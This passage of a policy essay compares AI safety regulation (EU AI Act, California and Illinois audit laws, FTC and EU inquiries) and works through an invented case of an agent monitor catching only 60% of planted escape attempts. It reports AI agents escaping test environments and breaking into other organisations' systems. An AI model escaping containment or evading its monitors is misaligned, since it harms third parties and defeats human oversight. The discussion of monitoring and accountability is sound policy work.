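The two laws may matter more once another law requires audits and creates a need for auditors. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

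### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts more pressure on developers to respond. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can require the developer to reduce any serious systemic risk they find.

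A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be 0.01% of that company's revenue, so the company would probably worry more about publicity than about the fine.

The Commission can therefore choose the tester and penalise inaction, but both are at its discretion. The Act also sets no fixed deadline for developers to answer an outside tester's finding.

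Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which developers need not sign if they meet the Act's requirements another way. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. They report incidents that have caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ASIS International notes that the Code also calls for internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to appropriately.

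The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act, comes close to setting a deadline for a reasoned answer. Employers covered by the directive must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months after that, they must tell the person what they have done or plan to do, and why. But the directive covers only breaches of the law, so an engineer may notice dangers that fall outside it. It is also unclear how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco.

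### The regulators' inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic expects the inquiry could be expensive and could lead it to change how it designs its models.

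The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power can give legal force to a developer's public safety claims, but it also gives developers a reason to claim less. The FTC's privacy settlements have often required outside assessments every two years for up to 20 years, so a request for documents can lead to a lasting duty to change.

On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

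Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they never intended a real-world test, and the Commission could reply that the systems their agents broke into were real. If the companies win that argument, the Act will barely apply to some of the most serious incidents so far.

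OpenAI has asked for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) backed SB 813, AB 1405 and mandatory national rules, and admitted that the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supports. He also proposed that developers give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. This would have helped the organisations that did not notice Claude's attacks, but it would only require developers to disclose a break-in, not to fix its cause.

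### Objections to stronger rules

A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from looking for them. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely reads its logs will have less to report. Anthropic chose to widen its search for incidents, and might have stopped sooner if each discovery had led to a fine.

The American laws partly avoid this problem by penalising the failure to report an incident rather than the incident itself. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this has yet to be seen in practice. Legislators could go further and require developers to search for incidents, for example by making them check every log in which an agent might have reached the internet once a week.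 They could also treat developers that report their own incidents more leniently than those whose incidents are discovered by others, much as the FAA does with pilots.

Published details, such as how a model got past its monitor, can help attackers. California therefore keeps incident reports confidential and, from January 2027, will publish anonymous totals once a year. That is more secrecy than security requires. A public list could give the developer's name, the date, the severity and whether a retest had confirmed the fix. Attackers would learn very little from it, but customers could see which companies repeatedly left findings unresolved. In sensitive cases, the regulator could wait for the fix before adding the entry.

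The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for a similar reason, Citizen Portal reports.

This is a good objection to a rule that makes auditors certify models as safe. Illinois avoids the problem by having auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks, but that rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that its monitor will catch 95% of a model's attempts to leave a test environment, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both monitors catch 80%, only the first developer has clearly broken its promise.

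A deadline and a retest require much less agreement, because a developer can answer a specific finding, and a tester can check whether the fault is still there, even if no one has agreed on how safe a model must be. A legislator who could pass only two of the six rules should probably choose these.

The risk that auditors will side with the companies they examine is harder to remove. Illinois bans financial interests and payment by results, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire the same one next year. In one experiment, accountants became more lenient after reading that the company had hired them, even though no real fee was at stake. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, according to CalMatters'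 *AB 1405* (2026).

States could use California's register to assign auditors instead of letting developers choose, and have a different auditor repeat a random tenth of the tests. Regulators can also be captured or weakened, as the accounting oversight board has been since 2025. A law that sets the date when findings become public makes it harder for a weak regulator to withhold them, though it can't ensure that the other rules are enforced.

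### One warning under three regimes

An invented example shows how the rules could change what happens to a warning. An engineer at a large AI developer tests the company's agent-monitoring software by planting 50 fake attempts to leave a test environment. The monitor catches 30, or 60%, although managers had assumed it caught 95%. The engineer reports this on March 1. The company plans to release a new model on April 15, and its agents will need internet access for the final tests.

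| | Voluntary regime | Disclosure law like SB 53 | Law with a deadline and a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 31 | An executive replies that the release can't wait | The engineer gets an update that the company is investigating, and the directors see the report | The company must accept the finding or give reasons that others can test; it accepts |
| April 15 | The company releases the model | The company releases the model and publishes a transparency report | The agents stay offline until the monitor passes, so the release waits |
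| May | Nobody outside knows about the warning | The engineer has received two more updates, and the monitor is unchanged | An outside tester finds the first fix inadequate and the second one sound |
| Early June | The monitor still catches 60% | The monitor still catches 60% | The company releases the model with a working monitor |

The voluntary regime can work well if the executive who reads the engineer's email is willing to act on it. Many executives would fix the monitor at once, and the engineer would not need a law to make them do it. But if the executive dismisses the warning, the engineer can only give up, quit or leak it.

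The disclosure law gives the engineer an anonymous channel and some protection, and the directors can't later claim they didn't know. But the law doesn't stop the release. A weak monitor is not a critical safety incident, so the company doesn't have to report it to the state. Ignoring the result would be a violation if the company's framework had promised to catch 95% of attempts, but if it promised only continuous monitoring, the company has probably complied.

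The delay greatly affects the risk. Suppose the agents make five real attempts to leave their test environment that spring. A monitor that catches 60% of attempts has about an 8% chance of catching all five, while one that catches 95% has a 77% chance. If an agent gets out and copies another company's files without injuring anyone, even that might not count as a critical safety incident under a law like SB 53.

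Under the law with a deadline and a retest, the company trains its monitor on the 20 attempts it missed. In early May, an outside tester chosen by the regulator finds that the monitor catches all 50 of the original attempts but only 41 of 50 new ones, and records the finding as partly fixed. The company redesigns the monitor, which then catches 99 of 100 further attempts. A monitor that really caught only 95% of attempts would catch 99 or more out of 100 less than 4% of the time, so the tester closes the finding.

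The release comes nearly seven weeks late, a serious delay, though the company could have avoided much of it by starting the repair on March 1. Suppose instead that the engineer had been wrong because a separate barrier already blocked the 20 attempts that the monitor missed. The company could have rejected the finding with reasons and let the tester try the same attempts against the barrier, perhaps within a week. The release would then have gone ahead on April 15.
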